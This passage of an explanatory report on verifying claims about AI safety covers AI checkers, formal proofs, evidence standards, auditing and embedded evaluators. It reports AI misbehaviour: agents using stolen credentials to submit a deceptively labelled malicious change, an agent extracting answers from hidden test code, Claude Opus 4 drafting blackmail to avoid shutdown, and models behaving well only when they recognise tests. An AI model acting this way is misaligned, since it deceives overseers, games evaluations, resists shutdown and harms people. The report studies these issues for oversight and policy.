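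METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes these agents' judgement and reliability as significantly worse than those of human researchers. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. The investigators didn't notice either mistake for some time and expect that others remain. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' outputs were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

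The analysis agents also tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private code repository, with a description that made it look harmless. The analysis agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

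GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. METR found no specific case of the model lying in its analysis, but couldn't rule this out and wasn't confident it could detect such lies. People outside OpenAI ran the investigation, but much of their evidence came through this OpenAI model.

METR says the investigators could not have read everything themselves in the time available. Some of their methods were also easier to verify. For example, OpenAI supplied the exact times of 20 actions, which the investigators used to test their method for estimating the times of the others.

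People can also recheck a random sample of an agent's work. If they recheck 100 of its classifications and find no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below 3%. But they need to sample the original transcripts too, because rechecking the points on a chart won't reveal whether the agent left others out.

### What a formal proof can settle

Mathematicians can check proofs automatically, without relying on a model's judgement. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes a theorem and its proof as code. A program then checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. It applies fixed rules, so the result doesn't depend on how convincing the argument sounds or who wrote it.

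In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model produced. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), many have Lean proofs, and OpenAI says the results without one could contain errors. Those results are leads to follow up until other mathematicians have checked them.

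Even when a manuscript has a Lean proof, someone still has to compare the formal statement with the claim in the text. Suppose a manuscript claims that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A correct formal statement would be:

For every number *n*, there is a larger number *p* such that *p* is prime and *p* + 2 is prime.

A small mistake could turn this into:

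For every number *n*, there is a larger number *p* such that, if *p* is prime, then *p* + 2 is prime.

The second statement is easy to prove by choosing a *p* that isn't prime, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. Lean would accept the proof, but we would learn nothing about twin primes. A wrong definition, or a set of assumptions that nothing can satisfy, can cause the same problem.

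Comparing the formal statement with the one in the manuscript is usually much less work than checking a long proof, but it takes someone who understands the subject and can follow the definitions. If one model wrote both statements, the same misunderstanding could affect both. Another model might catch it, but Lean can't, because the intended meaning isn't part of its input.

Most claims about AI systems can't be proved this way. A program can confirm that a reported average matches the recorded scores, but it can't prove that the scores measure honesty.

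### What to delegate

Relying on an AI checker to find faults is safer than relying on it to show that a project has none. If the checker reports that a file is missing or that a score came from only 20 examples, a person can usually confirm this in minutes. But when it reports no faults, the reader needs to know how often it misses them.

A team can estimate how well an AI checker works by planting faults in some projects and leaving others clean. Suppose the checker catches 80% of the planted faults and wrongly flags 20% of the clean projects. If 30 of the next 100 projects have such a fault, it will flag 24 of them and 14 clean ones. People then have 38 projects to examine instead of 100, but six of the 62 that passed are still faulty. The real number of faulty projects that pass could be higher, because people can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of.

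AI systems can rerun code, compare the output with the reported numbers, look for missing controls and search long records for passages worth reading, as long as people check samples of the work. Current systems aren't reliable enough to decide whether a test measures the right thing, whether the evidence supports the conclusion or how much a fault matters. An AI checker is especially likely to share an AI author's error if both learned the same published answer, if the instructions have an obvious but wrong interpretation, or if the record contains a plausible excuse for bad behaviour.

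Using a model from another developer reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Claude and GPT-5 both showed signs of remembering the same circuit. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw many of the same failures, including weak experiments and no original contribution. Starting a fresh session with the same model helps even less, because it clears the earlier conversation but leaves the model's training unchanged. Several passes from one model are therefore little more evidence than one pass.

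## Does a warning need less proof than a reassurance?

People can usually confirm a fault that an AI checker reports, but when it reports none, they have to guess what it missed. The same is true of tests for dangerous abilities, which is one reason to think a warning about an AI system needs less proof than a reassurance. Whether it does depends on what the warning claims and what someone plans to do about it.

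### What success and failure prove

One success in a properly run test is enough to show that a model can break into a well-defended network, but even a hundred failures don't show that it can't, because the testers may not have found the right prompts or tools. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes this as a difference between lower and upper bounds. A success sets a lower bound on what the model can do, but failures can't set an upper bound because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out its best performance.

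Their main example is the security benchmark CyberSecEval 2. In the first results, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of software fault. Another team, Project Naptime, then gave the same model a better harness, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it had several attempts. Treating the first score as a limit would have greatly underestimated what the model could do.

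Barnett and Thiergart allow a partial exception for misuse by people. Testers need to find only what an attacker could get the model to do, not everything it could do. They may have advantages over attackers, such as a version of the model without safety training. If skilled testers with these advantages can't get the model to do something harmful, weaker attackers probably can't either. The reassurance no longer holds if the developer publishes the model's weights or someone steals them, because attackers can then use the same methods as the testers. It also doesn't cover a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no tester brought out.

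Many warnings, however, go beyond a model's *capability* (what it can do), and a single example can't establish them. One lie shows that a model can deceive its user, but a claim about its *propensity* (what it tends to do) needs a rate, measured in situations that resemble ordinary use. The claim that a model makes attacks more likely needs a comparison with what attackers could do without it. Even for a capability, someone has to check that the success was genuine. When GPT-5.6 Sol extracted an expected answer from hidden source code in one of METR's tasks, it showed skill at finding the answer, but not at the task itself.

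### Weighing the two mistakes

The other argument for treating warnings differently is that some mistakes do more harm than others. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't decide whether they have enough evidence for a hypothesis without considering how bad it would be to get it wrong. We should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one *inductive risk*. Heather Douglas extended the argument to choices scientists make earlier in a study, such as how to classify ambiguous data. An AI evaluator faces a similar choice when it's unclear whether a transcript shows a model deceiving someone.

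For a decision, the argument can be put as a simple rule. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L* if the danger is real. If *p* is the probability that it is real, the precaution is worth taking when:

*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ *L*

A warning needs less proof to justify a precaution that requires little sacrifice, but no less proof to be believed. If the loss would be 50 times as large as the sacrifice, the precaution is worth taking whenever the danger is more than 2% likely. Someone can therefore act on a warning that they think is almost certainly false. If the sacrifice is half as large as the loss, because the precaution means giving up a very useful product, the danger has to be more than 50% likely.

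One objection is that researchers should report probabilities and let other people weigh the stakes. Researchers can't avoid weighing them entirely, since somebody has to decide how to count an ambiguous transcript, but they should keep this separate from estimating probabilities as far as they can. If a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that a model schemes, but writes that it does because the stakes are so high, a regulator who reads the paper will weigh the stakes again and have no way to know they were already counted.

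*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) applies a version of the cost argument to regulation. It responds to politicians and researchers who wanted strong evidence of harm before governments acted. In 2024, for example, Governor Gavin Newsom and several California members of Congress opposed a state AI bill partly because it addressed future risks that nobody had observed.

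Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a public report on why its Bing Chat assistant had threatened users in 2023. Researchers also focus more on harms that are easy to measure. A good record can mislead when failures are rare and sudden. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Industries have also used demands for proof to delay regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped with such a campaign, later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

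The tobacco comparison is a good reason to ask who benefits from waiting, but it doesn't show that any particular request for evidence is insincere. Casper and colleagues make a stronger argument by separating two kinds of rule. *Substantive* rules limit what developers may do with their systems, and *process* rules limit how they do it, such as by requiring them to register large models, report incidents or pay for outside risk assessments. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

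This fits the cost rule, since process rules usually cost less. It also puts Casper and colleagues closer to their opponents than their paper's title suggests. One of the articles they criticise sets a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies, and registering a model is not a highly committal policy.

### The case against cheap warnings

Acting on weaker evidence when the possible loss is larger can also justify too much, because someone can imagine a loss large enough to make almost any frightening claim worth acting on. False warnings use up attention and money, and people who have heard several may ignore a true one.

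Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, give the most detailed criticism of this kind in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025). They examine research on *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers don't want, and compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs. On first seeing a swan she signed "water bird", apparently combining words to make a new meaning. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped that his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, would one day interpret for wild apes. But Terrace recorded every interaction between Nim and his trainers, and the recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. One 16-sign "sentence" consisted entirely of repeated requests for an orange. After Terrace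 published his results, funders withdrew from the field.

Summerfield and colleagues see the same mistakes in research on scheming, starting with a reliance on anecdotes. In a famous story from GPT-4's system card, the model tried to hire a TaskRabbit worker to solve a puzzle that keeps out bots, and falsely claimed to be blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model.

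Many studies also lack adequate controls. In one, researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions about hazardous subjects, and the models did. The researchers concluded that evaluators must watch for models that deliberately underperform, but Summerfield and colleagues point out that the models may only have been following instructions. In other studies, researchers tell a model both to finish a task no matter what and to shut down. If the model wavers, they report that it is trying to avoid shutdown. As a control, Summerfield and colleagues propose giving the model equally contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend. If it wavers just as much, it is behaving the same way in both cases, and the shutdown result seems more alarming only because of the scenario.

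They also object that the field has no agreed theory of what would count as evidence of scheming, and that researchers describe their results in terms of what models want or understand. A model that convincingly plays a schemer gives us very little evidence of how it behaves outside that role. The researchers' motives make these problems worse. Many belong to a close community that already expects AI to become dangerous, and a researcher who thinks the stakes are enormous may feel that overstating a result is responsible.

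None of this shows that AI systems don't scheme. Summerfield and colleagues say that they want better methods because they take the risk seriously, and that some studies already use good ones.

### The blackmail study

People on both sides of this dispute have used the same Anthropic study as an example. According to The Decoder, Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies as email agents in simulated businesses, with access to sensitive data. In one scenario, the model discovered that a manager was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 then drafted an email, "on its own" in The Decoder's words, threatening to reveal the affair unless he stopped the shutdown.

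Nobody told the model to blackmail anyone, but the researchers had removed other options. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, explains how in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* If a model planned to email the chief executive, the researchers added a line to the prompt saying that he was on a plane and out of reach. They continued until the harmful action looked like the best way for the model to achieve its goal, though it could still accept being replaced.

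The blackmail made headlines around the world and came up in Congress. According to Transformer, most of the coverage didn't emphasise that the researchers had repeatedly tried to produce this behaviour. Some reports were more careful. Fortune (2025) described a scenario in which most of the models took actions that led to an executive's death, but called the scenario constructed and noted that current models weren't in a position to do this. David Sacks, President Trump's AI czar at the time, cited the study as proof that researchers can easily steer a model to produce a result that makes headlines.

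Lynch told Transformer that he wanted to educate people about the risks and that a shocking demonstration was the best way to do that. Evan Hubinger, another of the researchers, said the team had been very open that this was a stress test and wasn't necessarily to blame for other people's misreadings. Sören Mindermann, a third, thought the UK institute's criticisms applied to fewer studies than a quick reader might assume. He agreed that machine learning researchers need better training in experimental design, but expected the field to keep needing fast, rough exploration too, because the models change so quickly.

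This defence works for a narrow claim. The study shows that models can choose blackmail without being told to when they have few other options. That finding is worth following up, and it justifies simple precautions, such as having a person approve an agent's emails before it sends them. The study doesn't measure how often models would do this in a real company. Researchers could learn more by restoring the missing options one at a time, removing the threat of shutdown, or replacing the affair with a harmless secret. If the model sends threatening emails even when nobody is about to shut it down, self-preservation can't be the whole explanation.

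Later events have weakened the argument that models do harm only when researchers script it. Nobody designed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to produce a frightening result. But the agents were apparently trying to learn how a test's scorer worked, so the attack isn't evidence that models blackmail people to avoid being shut down.

### From benchmark scores to a laboratory trial

Researchers have followed up warnings about biological weapons based on benchmark scores with a randomised trial. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post about the trial's lessons published by METR (2026). This raised the possibility that a model could help a novice do dangerous laboratory work.

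Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards that the company introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. They included classifiers that block a narrow range of requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights. Anthropic said it had not determined whether the model needed these safeguards, and that it might remove or adjust them if the model turned out to be below the danger threshold. The company's policy at the time required stronger protection for any model that it couldn't show to be sufficiently far below the threshold, so a warning needed less proof than a reassurance.

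The following month, Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, examined how eight AI companies tested their models for biological risk. They found no published information on whether four of them (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had run such tests. Models had already reached very high scores on most of the public benchmarks the other four used. These companies often described their other tests so briefly that outsiders couldn't tell what they measured. In one of Anthropic's trials, for example, people using only the internet scored 25%, and the threshold for concern was five times that, or 125%, but Anthropic hadn't explained what the maximum possible score was.

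Ho and Berg also argue that a low score on these benchmarks is good evidence that a model adds little risk, while a high score is ambiguous. This is consistent with the logic of lower and upper bounds, because those bounds apply to the model's ability to answer questions, and Ho and Berg are judging risk. A high score proves that the model can answer the questions, but not that a novice could use the answers at a laboratory bench, where success may depend on manual skill and equipment. A model that can't answer the questions is unlikely to be much help there, as long as the testers have elicited its abilities well.

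They concluded that the tests weren't strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that Anthropic's precautions were still largely justified. Both conclusions can be right, because precautions can be justified while the question is still open, even without strong evidence of the danger.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) later ran the trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that modelled how scientists produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The staff who assessed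 the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. This surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had made predictions. In one survey, they had expected 27% with AI and 12% without it.

Too few people succeeded for the result to show that AI made no difference. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI making success much less likely or more than twice as likely. With a success rate as low as the internet group's, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

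Other results favoured AI. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though none of these differences was statistically significant among all the participants. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis only after low completion rates had weakened the planned one, so the estimate is a hypothesis for the next trial to test.

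The trial also didn't test newer models. Four frontier models came out while it was running, and developers have released several generations since mid-2025. It tested novices, so it didn't measure how much AI would help experts. The participants may not have got the most out of the models either, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for help. But the work was easier than it would be for an attacker, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as an estimate of the worst case.

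Even so, the trial led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat, according to METR's post, which gives the personal views of one of the people who ran the trial. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk also moved closer together after the forecasters saw the results and one another's predictions.

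The trial doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong to add safeguards, because the company had to decide before the results existed. METR's post recommends building safeguards early, since they take months to develop, and running trials about twice a year for about what a leading benchmark costs (this trial cost $1.9 million). In the meantime, developers may be able to tolerate some extra risk if they can tighten safeguards after release, which they can't do once they have published a model's weights. Regular trials would also give developers a reason to lift precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. Otherwise, a safeguard adopted because of an unverified warning could become permanent without anyone testing the warning.

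### How much a clean result reassures

A reassurance can't be certain, but it can still be strong or weak. Alexa Pan argued in July 2026 that a clean alignment assessment is worth only as much as its chance of detecting a real problem. If the assessment never raises a false alarm, the calculation is:

probability of a problem after a clean result = prior × miss rate ÷ (prior × miss rate + 1 − prior)

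The miss rate is the share of real problems that an assessment fails to detect. Suppose the prior probability of a serious problem is 5%, so 50 of 1,000 models have one. An assessment that detects 90% of problems misses five, so five of the 955 models with clean results have a problem, or about 0.5%. An assessment that detects 30% misses 35, so about 3.6% of the models with clean results have a problem.

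| Chance of detecting a real problem | After a clean result, from a 5% prior | After a clean result, from a 20% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| 60% | 2.1% | 9.1% |
| 30% | 3.6% | 14.9% |
| 0% | 5% | 20% |

Both assessments lead to the same sentence in a system card, that testers found no serious problem. In the earlier example, the precaution is worth taking if the probability of a problem is above 2%, and only the better assessment would justify dropping it. Starting from a 5% prior, an assessment has to detect at least 61% of real problems to bring the probability down to 2%. The precaution was already worth taking before anyone ran a test, so only the reassurance needs proof in this case.

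False alarms make warnings less reliable too. If the weaker assessment also flags 10% of the models that have no problem, a model it flags has only about a 14% chance of having one. That chance justifies an easy precaution and a closer look, but not an announcement that the model is dangerous.

By the same reasoning, the biology trial's main result should reassure people only a little. Suppose someone thought AI was equally likely to double a novice's odds of success or to make no difference. If the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling and a 5% chance of a false alarm, learning only that the result wasn't significant should lower the probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%. The full data should lower it somewhat further, since the AI group did slightly worse on the core tasks.

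Developers rarely know the detection rate of an alignment assessment. They can estimate it by planting faults, as with an AI checker, but real faults may be harder to find. They also need to be clear about what they tested. Three days after publishing a report on the risks of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that its red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat a safeguard, had covered one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. The component's detection rate could understate the full system's if other parts catch what it misses, or overstate it if a model can avoid the component.

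Running more assessments helps only if they don't all miss the same problems. If two independent assessments each detect 30% of problems and both find nothing, a 5% prior probability of a problem falls to about 2.5%. With ten such assessments, it falls to about 0.1%. But a model that recognises tests might behave well in all of them. Barnett and Thiergart make a similar point about *honeypots*, staged situations in which a model could do harm apparently without being caught. Bad behaviour in a honeypot reveals a problem, but a model may behave well only because it noticed the trap. If none of the assessments can detect half of all real problems, the probability will stay above about 2.6% however many clean results there are. To get it under 2%, the developer would need a different kind of test, such as one that examines the model's internal activity or its behaviour in real use.

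## How can outsiders check a claim when the evidence is confidential?

To test what happens inside a model, or how it behaves in real use, outsiders need material that developers rarely publish, such as the model's weights, its training records and logs of how the developer's own staff use it. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, so *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends an arrangement that other industries already use, in which independent auditors examine the private evidence and publish a conclusion that others can rely on.

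Readers then have to trust the auditors instead of the developer. How much trust the auditors deserve depends on what they could examine, whether the developer chose it, and how much they were free to publish.

### Testing the model directly

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of access to a model. With *black-box* access, testers send prompts and read the answers, and sometimes the model's written reasoning. This can be enough to show that a model has a dangerous ability. But if testers can use only the public version, its safeguards may hide what the model can do, and request limits may leave them with too few answers for reliable statistics.

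*Grey-box* access adds some internal data, such as how probable each word of an answer was. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. Testers who can only read its answers would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With the probabilities, they can calculate how likely that exact answer is without waiting for it to appear. The result is a minimum for the chance that the model gives the dangerous information, because it could also give it in other words.

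*White-box* access lets testers examine all the model's internal activity and train it further, which may be necessary to check that a developer has really removed an ability. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that black-box tests have been useful for preliminary assessment but that evaluators looking for deception need deeper access. Apollo tests AI systems for scheming, so it would benefit from such access, but its argument fits the earlier point that a model may behave well because it recognises a test.

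Testers also need information and time. Charnock and colleagues combine the first two into three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the results |

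Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, while some outside assessments have lasted more than 20 working days. Testers with more time can design, debug and rerun their own tests. A week of white-box access may therefore be less useful than a month of black-box access if the testers spend most of the week getting their software to work.

Deeper access carries risks for the developer. Outsiders can use word probabilities to work out a model's size and some of its design, and a dishonest tester could use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, logs of everything a visitor does, and rooms where visitors can read documents but not remove them. Testers can also send experiments to the developer's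 servers and receive only the results, so the developer doesn't have to hand over the weights.

### Proving which model took the test

If the developer runs the experiments, outside testers have to trust that it used the model it named. They might never notice if it used a weaker one. Cryptography and secure hardware could in principle prove which model it used without revealing the weights.

The developer would first publish a *fingerprint* of the weights, a short string that a standard formula computes from the file. Changing even one weight gives a different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the fingerprint to the weights. The testers would also publish fingerprints of their questions and scoring program. The developer would then run the test in a *secure enclave*, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter.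 The chip would sign a record containing the fingerprints and the score, and anyone could check the signature using the manufacturer's public key. Outsiders would still have to trust the manufacturer, and hope that nobody had found a way into the enclave.

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows mathematically that a model with a particular fingerprint gets a particular score on a test, without revealing anything else about the weights or relying on a trusted chip. To produce the proof, the developer has to convert all the model's calculations into a form that others can verify. This takes much more computing than running the model, and a large model already does billions of calculations for every word it writes.

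Charnock and colleagues think these privacy-preserving tools probably need to become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate before people can rely on them at scale. Secure enclaves, for instance, still require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

Even a perfect proof would settle only a small part of a safety claim. It could show that the named model scored 3% on a hacking test, but not that the testers used a good harness or that customers receive the same model. A developer could also run the test many times and publish a valid proof of only the most reassuring run. If luck produces a reassuring score in 10% of runs, a developer that runs the test 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one. The testers could prevent this by choosing fresh questions at the last moment and accepting only the first run.

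### Reading the unredacted evidence

Outsiders can also review how the developer carried out its own assessment and whether the results support its conclusions, without testing the model themselves. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, calls this *confirmation*.

METR has checked Anthropic's claims against confidential evidence several times. In March 2026 it reviewed the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, using an unredacted copy and other private material. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the report generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved it in places. METR had seen versions from February and early March, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the later one.

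In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 and any less capable Anthropic model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) published an original and an updated review, and recommended the original, which covered the report as Anthropic first sent it. Publishing the original review is good practice because readers can see what the reviewers thought before the developer could respond. METR also promised a further review if Anthropic's public changes materially affected METR's opinions.

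Reviews like these make it less likely that a public report misrepresents the private evidence, but they are less useful for checking whether that evidence is complete. If a developer ran twelve tests and sent the reviewers the results of ten, the reviewers could check those ten thoroughly and never hear about the other two. To discover missing tests, they would have to search the developer's records or talk to the people who ran the tests.

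METR came closer to this in a study, published on 5 November 2026, of how quickly Anthropic's research was speeding up. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR interviewed employees and analysed internal data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the interval around this estimate as about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI itself was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

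Anthropic removed some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, "We redacted a lot", and acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing what was speeding up Anthropic's AI development would have harmed the company commercially and shown other companies how to go faster.

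His reason is plausible, and Anthropic let METR publish a headline finding that was awkward for a company whose chief executive was calling for a slowdown. But readers can't check whether the hidden findings support METR's conclusions. A second team with the same access could, which would be especially useful because METR's own staff disagreed about parts of the analysis. METR doesn't accept payment for such work and relies on donations, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

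### How much assurance an audit provides

Two audits can reach the same conclusion after taking very different amounts on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference.

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and their conclusions are mostly limited to a particular system. Brundage and colleagues considered this the best level anyone was achieving in January 2026 and recommended it as a baseline for all frontier model developers.

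At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole company. For example, they might look at how staff use an unreleased model, which could do harm without ever reaching a customer. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. Auditors at these levels would assume less and examine the full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks. At AAL-4, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. The example of the two missing tests shows why this is difficult. To rule out deception, auditors need a way to know that they have all the records and that the model they tested is the one the company uses. The technical proofs would help much more with confirming the model's identity than with confirming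 that the records are complete.

An audit's conclusions can go out of date within days or weeks if the company changes a model or its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and to treat it as expired once those conditions change. They recommend occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, extra reviews after a major release or incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes quickly.

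Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that would carry out these audits, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they have an interest in the proposal. The paper does address the main danger, that a company may look for a lenient auditor. It recommends standard contracts, disclosure of financial relationships, and a waiting period before anyone moves between a developer and an auditor.

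### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, the leaders of several AI companies called for *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to non-public models, records and staff. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to this on 12 September. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access".

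Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter sets five conditions:

- Evaluators control what they write, disclose conflicts of interest, have no other significant business with the company, and never accept payment that depends on their findings.
- Companies embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
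- Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. Companies may redact only to protect critical interests such as security and privacy, and only within a time limit.
- Companies don't retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators' funding doesn't depend on staying in favour.
- Evaluators have the same access as senior employees doing comparable risk assessments, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties, and can talk to relevant staff one to one.

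Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools broadly similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic's employees can talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risks, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

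METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories it defined in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Readers could then at least learn whether METR thought Anthropic was withholding something it should have disclosed.

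These terms come close to meeting the forum's conditions on access and publication. The main gap in access is the model's architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks, since the evaluators may also work for other companies, but that it generally tries to share architectural details when the stakes justify it. Withholding them could matter a lot for some claims. For example, if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, evaluators would need to know about the design to judge how well monitoring works.

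The arrangement is further from meeting the condition about using several organisations, because METR is the only one with this much access. Anthropic has two lower tiers of access. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can publish without permission, while those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic compares the top tier to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that banks get teams of rotating examiners and "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." A team of that size can still check a few important claims thoroughly, as long as it chooses the claims itself and says which ones it didn't check.

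An announcement that evaluators have access, including desks and laptops, also isn't evidence that a model is safer. Readers can't judge that until the evaluators report what they found.

### The arrangements at OpenAI

OpenAI had already tried a smaller version. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its system for monitoring agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* says the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI accompanied them on site and their devices never left the building. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored.

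This is good evidence that embedded evaluators can find faults that a company has missed, but the published account was thin. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI had the right to redact that summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose any redactions. There is also less evidence for the repairs than for the faults, because METR and Redwood hadn't verified OpenAI's statement that it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards. Their findings concerned the system as it stood by 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it during the review.

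OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (ITPro) and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi) quote the company's description of what each organisation will do.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Within that run, METR can choose its priorities and experiments, and can sample the model's attempts at tasks, intermediate versions of the model and the monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than METR's proposal for alignment assessments, which called for a broad survey of misalignment. According to thezvi, METR had also asked to analyse incidents inside the company, citing the Hugging Face attack as an example. METR will also assess OpenAI's monitoring if the two can agree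 on the scope.

Because the agreement differs from METR's proposal, a finding of no problems would apply to only one run. A problem might still have arisen in another run, or only once staff started using the model.

Transluce, a nonprofit research group, has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two organisations plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would have broader access and learn how test results influence decisions to release a model.

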